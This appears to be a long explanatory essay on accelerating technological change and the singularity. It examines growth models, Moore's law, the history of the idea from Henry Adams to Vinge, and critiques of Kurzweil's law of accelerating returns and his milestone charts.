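# Accelerating technological change and the singularity as a common belief in Silicon Valley

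## What does it mean to say that technology improves exponentially or faster?

Accelerating technological change is the idea that technology changes more in each decade than in the one before. The strongest version of the idea is that this acceleration leads to a technological singularity, a supposed future point at which change becomes too fast or too alien for people to foresee or follow, usually because machines have surpassed human intelligence. Mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have discussed such a point since the 1950s, and many founders, investors and engineers in Silicon Valley now treat it as common knowledge.

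Disputes about accelerating technological change often arise from imprecise language. People call a technology "exponential" when they mean only that it is improving quickly, and they use "singularity" for several different events. They also conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that some technologies, such as computer chips, improve exponentially, which means by a constant percentage per period. The second is that technology as a whole improves this way. The third and boldest is that technological progress as a whole speeds up until it reaches a singularity.

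Exponential progress in some technologies does not mean that technology as a whole is improving exponentially. In the business book *The Second Machine Age*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT write that "technical progress" in general is "improving exponentially". *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI research group, quotes the line and accepts the weaker claim that exponential trends in technology are surprisingly common. Suppose that computing makes up half the cost of a product and halves in price every two years, while the other half of the cost never changes. The product gets 25% cheaper in the first two years, but it never gets more than 50% cheaper, however long the trend lasts. Exponential progress in one part gives exponential progress in the whole only if the other parts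 keep up, or if the fast part also speeds up the slow ones.

### Exponential growth and Moore's law

A quantity x grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size. In symbols, x′ = kx, where x′ is the rate of change of x and k is the growth rate. The solution is x(t) = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k, however large x becomes.

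Exponential growth can be slow under this definition. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that pays 1% interest a year. Its balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. According to Felten, computing is unusual for the size of its k.

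The best-known case is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the interval to two years. People now also apply the name to the speed of computers, to their price-performance (how much capability one unit of money buys) and sometimes to technology in general. The popular version has a doubling time of 18 months, or growth of about 60% a year. At that rate, Felten counts 33 doublings over roughly fifty years, a rise of nearly ten-billion-fold. With Moore's two-year interval, the same period has 25 doublings and a rise of about 34-million-fold, some 250 times less. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) write in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* that Moore's law has created a "popular perception of exponential progress" in information technology. They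 tested that perception on six long data series and rejected a pure exponential in each.

### Growth that is faster than exponential

Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. The kind that matters most for the singularity is hyperbolic growth, which changes the exponential equation only slightly, to x′ = kx^(1+ε) with ε above zero. Doubling x then more than doubles its rate of increase.

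Adding up the time that each small gain in x takes shows that growth from x₀ to a higher value x takes (1/εk)(1/x₀^ε − 1/x^ε). As x grows without limit, the second term in the bracket vanishes and the total stays finite. A curve that starts at time t₀ therefore reaches infinity at t₀ + 1/(εkx₀^ε), a date mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. For an exponential, the same sum is ln(x/x₀)/k, which has no upper bound, so an exponential grows without limit but is finite at every date.

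On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes a fixed fraction, 2^(−ε), of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.15, the doublings last 10 years, 9 years, 8.1 years and so on. These times add up to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. On an exponential curve with a constant doubling time of 10 years, only ten fit, and the quantity ends the century 1,024 times as large as it began.

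The end date in this example depends only on the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which later ones shrink. If the starting level were a trillion times lower, the curve would still reach infinity on the same day. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the physicist who blogs as titotal, points out this property in a forecast of rapid AI progress that used such a curve. titotal accepts that a curve of this kind may serve as an approximation over a short period, but objects that "superexponential" describes infinitely many curves, so a forecaster has to argue for the one chosen. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters conceded some outright errors but defended the attempt, arguing that the alternative to an imperfect model is unaided intuition.

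Some superexponential curves never reach infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works through the standard case, x′ = x ln x. The growth rate, ln x, grows exponentially over time, so x grows double exponentially. The solution, x = x₀^(e^t), eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. A slightly different equation, x′ = x(ln x)², does produce a singularity. A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence that a singularity is coming. Ord notes that if a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the quantity follows roughly e^(0.05t²), which never reaches a singularity.

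Felten doubts that superexponential growth matters much in practice, because he finds virtually nothing in nature or society that grows this way. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in a comment under Felten's post, writing that human population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Christiano does not expect growth rates to rise forever either. For him, the question is whether they can still reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would consider a singularity regardless of what happened to growth afterwards.

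Ord replies that he is not sure anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Those who use hyperbolic models expect them to fit for a while and then fail, much as the equations of gravity yield infinities at points where physicists take the theory to break down. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, rightly complains that critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because the mathematics contains an infinity. Believers are also mistaken if they treat the date at which a fitted hyperbola becomes infinite as the date of an event, since the model stops being valid at some unknown point before then.

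### Growth that levels off

Real growth runs into limits. The simplest equation with a limit is the logistic one, x′ = kx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. While x is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. The percentage growth rate falls as x rises, drops to half its initial value when x reaches half the ceiling, and approaches zero as x nears K. The curve is shaped like a stretched S.

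Forecasters can easily miss the slowdown because it shows up late. At 10% of the ceiling the bracket equals 0.9, so x still grows at 90% of its initial rate. A technology that has climbed from 0.1% of its ceiling to 10% has improved a hundredfold, while its growth rate has dropped by only about a tenth. Ordinary measurement errors can hide a change of that size. Forecasters also cannot distinguish an exponential from a hyperbola using early data. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) describes current exponential trends as "fully consistent" with its model, which ends in a singularity.

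The table follows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double in about ten years.

| Year | Logistic, ceiling of 100 | Constant 10-year doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 24 | 32 | 96 |
| 90 | 84 | 512 | 3.8 million |
| 99 | 91 | 955 | 14 trillion |
| 100 | 91 | 1,024 | infinite |

After twenty years the three values are so close that an analyst whose measurements were off by 10% could not tell which curve was right. Eighty years later, one has almost stopped growing and another is too large to fit on the chart. Two doublings of data are not enough to identify the curve, so choosing one requires some reason to expect a ceiling or a feedback.

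There are good reasons to expect exponential growth to end eventually. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so anything that needs matter or energy must at some point grow more slowly than an exponential. The limits of knowledge are harder to judge, since nobody knows how many useful facts there are to find. Believers in a singularity can accept this and answer that the height of the limit is what matters. If it is many orders of magnitude above the present level, most of the interesting history happens before growth slows.

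### Why an exponential has no special point

On ordinary axes, an exponential curve seems to have a knee, where a long flat stretch turns into a steep climb, but the knee is an effect of the graph's scale. An exponential grows by the same factor in every fifty-year period, so the curve from 2026 to 2076 has the same shape as the curve from 1976 to 2026, with larger numbers on the vertical axis. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

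The sense of living at a turning point is poor evidence of one. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for information technology, points out that if storage doubles every 18 months, the next 18 months will bring as much new storage as all the storage ever built. That would have been true at any moment while the trend held. Hyperbolic growth also has no date at which slow growth turns into fast growth, because its growth rate rises steadily, as *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) shows. Unlike an exponential, though, a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date.

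Exponential growth cannot by itself produce a singularity, but it can carry a technology past a threshold that matters for some other reason. Linear growth can do the same. In a model that Sandberg describes, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by equal steps, so machines pass an important threshold without any acceleration. The threshold that people usually have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Many researchers would test for AGI by looking for roughly human performance on most of the abilities that tests measure. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reports that the AI researcher François Chollet disagrees, holding that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. A system might reach AGI by one definition but not the other, so a date for AGI means little unless the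 definition is given.

Whether progress counts as exponential also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale for players. But the Elo scale is essentially logarithmic, so each gain of a given number of points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor. Measured in odds, the same programs have improved exponentially, and Ord sees no clear fact about which description is right. The problem is worse for technology as a whole, which has no natural unit.

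Switching between a quantity and its logarithm does not remove a finite-time singularity, because if one goes to infinity at some date, so does the other. Switching to a measure with an upper bound can remove it, however. For example, as a machine approaches perfect reliability at a task, the average time between its failures goes to infinity, while its success rate only rises to 100%. A machine could become this reliable and still be unable to do any other task.

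### Three meanings of "technological singularity"

Sandberg collected nine meanings of the term "singularity" and found that most discussion falls into three groups: accelerating change, a limit to prediction, and an intelligence explosion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the same three groups in a 2007 essay for MIRI, and had separated a modest core claim from a strong claim within each.

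The modest version of accelerating change is that new technology helps people develop further technology faster, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong version adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky's main example of an advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

Some people use "singularity" as the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge did, to mean a limit to prediction. They argue that once something smarter than people exists, the future will become stranger than anything in past experience. A stronger version of the claim holds that the future will become wholly unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do would require being as smart, just as predicting a chess computer's moves would require playing as well as the computer. This argument doesn't rule out all prediction,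 since a weak player who cannot foresee a strong program's moves can still safely predict that the program will win.

The intelligence explosion is I. J. Good's idea that a machine able to design better machines would start a runaway rise in machine intelligence. In the underlying loop, now called recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop better AI systems, which are then better at developing the next ones. The expected outcome is superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. Yudkowsky's strong version requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, one improvement would lead to an expected total of ten, including itself, before the process died out.

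Yudkowsky concluded that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law to predict the world of 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that the future stays predictable and that those machines don't change the pace of progress. Each kind of singularity could also occur without the others. Chips could improve at a steady percentage rate for another century without producing a machine that can do research. A superhuman machine could arrive after slow, regular progress and still make useful forecasting impossible. An intelligence explosion could begin after decades of stagnation, because Good's argument requires only a machine that can design machines well enough.

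Eden (2016) argues in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, that careful accounts of the singularity share three core ideas: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Yet Eden's survey includes the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson sees no reason, on the scale of cosmic history, to rank the arrival of superintelligence above earlier rises in complexity. Eden also warns that superintelligence need not mean AI, since some writers expect humans to reach it by enhancing their minds with technology.

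These differences determine which evidence is relevant. Sandberg thinks historical data on rates of change can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction. A chart of falling chip prices is relevant to accelerating change, but assessing an intelligence explosion requires knowing how much each round of machine-assisted research adds to the next.

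## Where did the idea of a technological singularity come from?

The idea of accelerating change is about sixty years older than the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. The American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of accelerating progress in 1904. Later writers kept his expectation of a break in history but explained it differently.

### Henry Adams and the law of acceleration

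In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams used coal to measure progress. He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because engines in 1900 drew three or four times more power from each ton than those of 1840. He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could travel on a 30,000-horsepower ship, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough.

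A constant ten-year doubling time is ordinary exponential growth. Adams got acceleration by assuming slower doubling in earlier centuries, for which he had no figures. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and admitted that "theory may assume what it likes" until the experts agreed. He also proposed a "formula of squares", in which the force drawing the human mind forward in one century is the square of the force in the century before. Squaring the force every century doubles its logarithm every century, which is double exponential growth. Adams chose the formula because it was simple, and wrote that any other would do as well. He expected that, at the rate of progress since 1800, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

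Five years later Adams turned the formula into a timetable. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", dated January 1909, appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The physicist Willard Gibbs had worked out rules for the phases of matter, such as ice, water and steam, and Adams supposed that human thought also passes through phases. He thought each natural force people learned to use strengthened nature's attraction on the mind and sped thought towards its next phase. He dated a Mechanical Phase from 1600, the time of Galileo and Bacon, to 1900. Each later phase would last the square root of the number of years in the one before.

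The square root of 300 is about 17.3, which Adams rounded to 17½, so an Electric Phase would end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is about 4.2, so an Ethereal Phase would then bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams added that if the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the series would run until about 2025. He did not show his working, but a phase of 400 years would lead to phases of 20 years and about 4.5 years, ending in mid-2024. The gap between 1921 and 2025 comes almost entirely from starting the count a century later.

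The scheme also fails for a simpler reason, which is that its result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, and the next phase would last about eight months. Thought would then have reached its limit before the end of 1905, whereas the same calculation in decades gives about 1978. The series also ends in 1921 only because Adams stopped there. Repeated square roots shrink towards one, so the next phase would have lasted about two years and the one after that about 1.4. Since no phase would ever have been shorter than a year, the series could have gone on forever.

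*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a history of arguments about AI's future, credits Adams with predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. This merges two calculations. Adams used the phrase for the twentieth century as a whole, in a scheme that gave successive phases the values 6, 36, 1,296 and then the square of 1,296. He was also less sure of the outcome than the phrase suggests. He thought that human thought might settle into a long stationary period, as John Stuart Mill had expected, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as water turning into vapour.

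### From von Neumann to Good

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing. In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function has no limit, not even an infinite one. Ulam paraphrased the remark in a single sentence, with no mechanism or date, and did not explain whether von Neumann meant the term that precisely.

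Von Neumann's own writing on the subject was more practical. In his 1955 *Fortune* essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he wrote that the accelerating industrial revolution had reached a limit on safety, though not on technological progress itself. Industry had always had more territory to expand into until the early twentieth century, but now the planet was too small. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation in which world population becomes infinite in 2026, but like von Neumann, they were describing people and their technology in general.

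I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that intelligent machines would themselves accelerate technological change. Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Good described an early version of his argument in 1959 and gave the full one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most later writers date to 1965.

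Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

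Much of this follows from the definition, since a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. But the explosion also requires that improvements not become too hard to find. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gains keep halving. The series never ends, yet no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure whether real research follows this pattern.

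Good opened the paper by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument is about what would happen once such a machine existed, so it doesn't depend on the date.

### Toffler and the limits of adaptation

Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* (1970) brought the idea of accelerating change to a mass audience. Toffler thought that each new technology makes more possible, because it can be combined with all the existing ones, and that new ideas were being put to use and spreading faster than before. He did not predict when the acceleration would end. He was concerned about the psychological limit on how much change people can handle, and he called the distress of facing too much change in too short a time "future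 shock."

In his best-known illustration, Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years. People spent about 650 of these in caves, and most of the goods in daily use in 1970 first appeared during the last one. The comparison is weaker than it looks. New goods replace old ones, so people in many earlier periods would also have found that much of what they used was recent.

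### Moravec, Vinge and the date

By the 1980s, computing had a long enough record for forecasters to extrapolate. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computation a machine would need to do the work of the human retina, then scaled the result up to the whole brain, which came to about ten trillion calculations per second. Assuming only that the price of computing would continue its steady exponential fall at the historical rate, he projected that a supercomputer would reach that level by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

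The obvious weakness in forecasts of when hardware would match the brain was the estimate of the brain's computing power. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's view that this would happen in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion.

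Moravec's side had a good reply to this kind of doubt. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of a thousand in 15 years and ten billion in 50. An error of a factor of ten million in estimating the brain's computing power would therefore shift the date by only 35 years, provided that the trend lasts. Vinge saw that the trend might not last. If the pessimists were right about neurons, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. In that case, there might never be a singularity.

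Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". According to Fisher and Severini, he was more certain in that piece that the singularity would come than of how it would happen. His 1993 paper, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that "wake up" along with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on the hardware trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within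 thirty years.

Vinge drew on Good to explain how the singularity would happen. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out actions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations much more quickly would solve problems faster still, and would also create even more intelligent successors in less time. He noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He also rejected Good's hope that the machine would be docile, arguing that such an intelligence would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

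Vinge added a social argument that Good's reasoning had not needed. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He concluded that if the singularity can happen, it will. The argument has some force against a ban by one country, but Vinge did not fully support his claim that it would hold even if every government understood and feared the threat.

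The hardware trend also does not show that software will keep up. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) considered the possibility that software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential growth in chips would then yield only linear growth in what computers can do. By then he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he still thought it the most likely future that avoided catastrophe. He also explained that he had chosen the word to mean a profound change in the rules, which did not require anything to become infinite.

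### The singularity as a cause, and its early critics

The idea gained a following in the late 1980s and 1990s. The Extropians formed around a magazine that the philosopher Max More co-founded in 1988. They hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, and they discussed the singularity at length on an early email list. Some enthusiasts who wanted to help bring about the singularity began to call themselves Singularitarians. One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, in 2000. He first hoped to speed up the arrival of superintelligence but later came to see it as a grave danger.

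Some early criticism came from the same circle. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's paper from scientists, philosophers and novelists. His own comment addressed a premise missing from Good's argument, about how hard each further improvement is to find. Hanson described an engineer that works on making itself 1% smarter, then repeats the task with its improved mind. If the task never gets harder, each round is about 1% quicker than the last, which is enough for a finite-time singularity. If each improvement is also 1% harder to find than the last, every round takes equally long and growth is only exponential. If the difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows down.

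Hanson thought experience suggested that improvements get harder to make. Average IQ scores had climbed for decades without accelerating, and computers had made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because in both cases people of roughly fixed biological ability were still doing the work. A believer can answer that Good's loop begins only when the designer itself improves.

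More doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to greater intelligence. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and have not worked out how to build a better mind. Faster machines would still have to wait for experiments and for slower people to cooperate. More conceded that millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, so he was mainly objecting to the idea of a transformation within days or weeks.

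Other contributors questioned the curves. One said that adding a simple resistive term to any equation removes the singularity, much as a ceiling turns an exponential into an S-curve. The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko said that forecasters had been excited in turn by population, energy use, space travel and computer power, and had moved on whenever growth slowed. He argued that people pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, so all of history seems to lead up to it.

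The novelist David Brin compared the singularity to older dreams of transcendence, including Marxism and the enthusiasm for space colonies, but he thought a singularity was highly likely because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that the alternative was "too awful to accept". That is more a reason to hope for a singularity than evidence that one will happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that superintelligence might come quickly but disagreed that nothing could be known about what would follow. He argued that the values of its makers, for example, would be a clue to what it would do. If people could not foresee any consequences of their actions beyond the singularity, he added, they would have no reason to try to make it go well.

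## How does Kurzweil argue for a law of accelerating returns, and does the argument hold?

Moravec and Vinge relied on a trend in computer hardware that might not last. Ray Kurzweil, who later joined Google, gave a reason to expect the trend to continue even after engineers can no longer improve the chips of the day. He named this reason the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), explained it in a 2001 essay and based two more books on it, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

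### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage supplies better tools for building the next. He counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. People also spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and Kurzweil expects this second feedback to make the growth rate itself grow exponentially.

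Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve. Engineers improve it until they exhaust its potential, then switch to one with a higher ceiling. He argues that progress across successive technologies stays exponential even though each one levels off. He could therefore predict that Moore's law would end by 2019 and still expect computing to keep improving.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. They span five technologies: electromechanical machines like those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. Kurzweil concluded that this growth was double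 exponential, a claim that statisticians can test on longer data series.

The chart supports his view that computing did not depend on one technology. But four successful transitions between technologies in one industry are weak evidence for a law about all technology, especially as Kurzweil chose that industry because it had improved so fast. The 2005 book adds charts of memory prices, internet hosts, gene databases and other fast-growing quantities. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that these look cherry-picked, since Kurzweil leaves out the many technologies that have not followed the law.

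A chain of S-curves also need not be exponential. Suppose each new technology raises the ceiling a thousandfold and takes twenty years to run its course. Computing then doubles about every two years for as long as the chain lasts. But if the next technology raises the ceiling only a hundredfold, the one after that only tenfold, and later ones hardly at all, the chain levels off too. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis gives two examples in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Chemists found the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. The number of stable elements and the size of Italy set obvious limits. Computing has physical limits too, though Kurzweil calculated that it would not approach them in the twenty-first century.

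Kurzweil suggested that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would succeed flat silicon chips. On an updated version of his chart, the seven most recent points are all Nvidia graphics processors, which are still integrated circuits. Chip designers thus kept the trend going longer than he expected without the change of technology that his theory calls for.

### The model and the dates

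The essay also gives a mathematical model, in which V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. This gives W′ = aW, or ordinary exponential growth. He then adds total spending on computing, which grows exponentially at a rate b. The equation becomes W′ = ae^(bt)W, and its solution, W = W₀e^((a/b)(e^(bt) − 1)), is a double exponential. The solution printed in the essay is mistaken, because it simplifies to the form e^(kt²), whose growth rate rises only linearly, but the equations support his conclusion.

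They do so only because the model assumes that discoveries never get harder to make. Suppose that doubling the stock of knowledge speeds up discovery by 41% rather than 100%, so that W′ is proportional to the square root of W. With constant spending, knowledge then grows roughly with the square of time, which is slower than any exponential. With exponentially growing spending, it settles into plain exponential growth. Robin Hanson had raised the same problem for Good's intelligence explosion three years earlier, and Kurzweil's model does not address it.

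Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his data and read dates off the curve. Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2049. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power in about 2023 and as much as all human brains combined in about 2049.

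Kurzweil thought an intelligent machine would need software as well as hardware, and that the most promising source for that software was the human brain, which researchers would scan in detail and copy. Allowing time for this, he expects AI by 2029 that can "do everything that any human being can do", as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him. He puts the singularity in 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He kept both dates in the 2024 book.

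Kurzweil chose the billionfold figure as his threshold, and nothing in the curve itself changes in 2045. A millionfold increase would also be enormous, and on the curve in his 2001 essay, computing power per dollar grows from a million times a given level to a billion times in only about seven years.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the year 2000's rate. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. The total depends on which rate he applies within each decade, as the table shows.

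| Rate applied to each decade | 20th century, in years of progress at the 2000 rate | 21st century, in the same units |
|---|---|---|
| The rate at its start | 10 | 10,230 |
| A continuously rising rate | 14.4 | 14,760 |
| The rate at its end | 20 | 20,460 |

Kurzweil's figure matches the last row, which applies to each whole decade the rate reached only at its end. The same shortcut explains his claim that a century's worth of progress would take 25 years from 2000, when with a continuously rising rate it takes 30. Each method gives the twenty-first century 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, so these corrections are fairly minor. If the ten-year doubling is right, the claim is right to within a factor of two.

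The calculation contains only plain exponential growth. The rate of progress in 2045 would be about 23 times the rate in 2000, and the century after this one would bring another 1,024-fold increase. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates "remain finite". In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) answered the writer Kevin Kelly's criticism of the idea of a singularity by saying that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which outsiders cannot see, and not a point of infinite density. This position is consistent, but it makes the singularity depend on how much change people can follow, and the calculation contains no estimate of that.

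Some of Kurzweil's wording does suggest an infinity. In *Reinventing humanity*, he wrote that the world would make another 20 years of progress in the 14 years to 2014, and then do the same again in only seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, a supplement to a book on human enhancement, objects that this soon becomes absurd if it continues. If the intervals kept halving, progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's ten-year doubling of the rate of progress does not have that consequence, because it gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which keep shrinking but whose total grows without limit.

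A "year of progress" is harder to define. Kurzweil can measure computing in calculations per dollar, but he has no such unit for technology as a whole. He instead used the rate of paradigm shifts, meaning fundamental changes in method, and judged that the time between them was halving every decade. His estimate of 20,000 years therefore depends on how he counted important past events.

### The chart of milestones

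The 2005 book plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer in a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Milestones billions of years ago came hundreds of millions of years apart, while recent ones came decades apart.

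A list of remembered events would produce this line even if history had not accelerated. People know far more about the last century than about any century in the Stone Age, so they name many recent events and few remote ones. Suppose an author lists three events for every tenfold step back in time, such as events 1,000, 464, 215 and 100 years ago. The gap after each event is always 54% of its age, and the points form a perfectly straight line on logarithmic axes. The gaps shrink towards zero at the date the author wrote the list, so a list made the same way in 1900 would have shown history converging on 1900.

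The layout of the chart makes the problem worse. The gap between two past milestones cannot be longer than the time since the earlier one. An event 50 years ago can have a gap of at most 50 years, and only events millions of years ago can have gaps of millions of years, so no point can appear in the upper part of the chart near the present. Points could appear in the lower part far from the present only if the list included events a few decades apart in the remote past, which nobody remembers or can date.

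Kelly took a similar view in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, calling the technological singularity an illusion that always seems about to happen. Kurzweil's best defence is that he drew on lists by many scientists and reference works, so the pattern does not reflect one person's taste. This addresses individual bias but not a bias that all the lists share, since people living at about the same time wrote nearly all of them. The chart is compatible with real acceleration, but it cannot show that acceleration happened, and its point of convergence is not evidence about what will happen in 2045.

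### Modis and the S-curve

One version of Kurzweil's chart used milestones compiled by Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) combined thirteen lists into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. He assumed that the milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, a milestone that comes 50 years before the next one adds twice as much complexity as one that comes 100 years before the next.

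Modis then fitted two curves to the complexity added by each milestone. On the first, an exponential, the gaps between milestones keep shrinking. On the second, the growth rate of an S-curve, they shrink to a minimum and then lengthen. The second curve fitted better and implied that the rate of change had already peaked. Modis later reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* that the exponential had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The S-curve predicted the next one around 2033.

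This test is fair in principle, but Modis judged his own forecast. When an acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, he doubted that people a thousand years from now would agree. He may well be right about Facebook, but someone else could have counted the smartphone or gene editing, which would have made the exponential look better.

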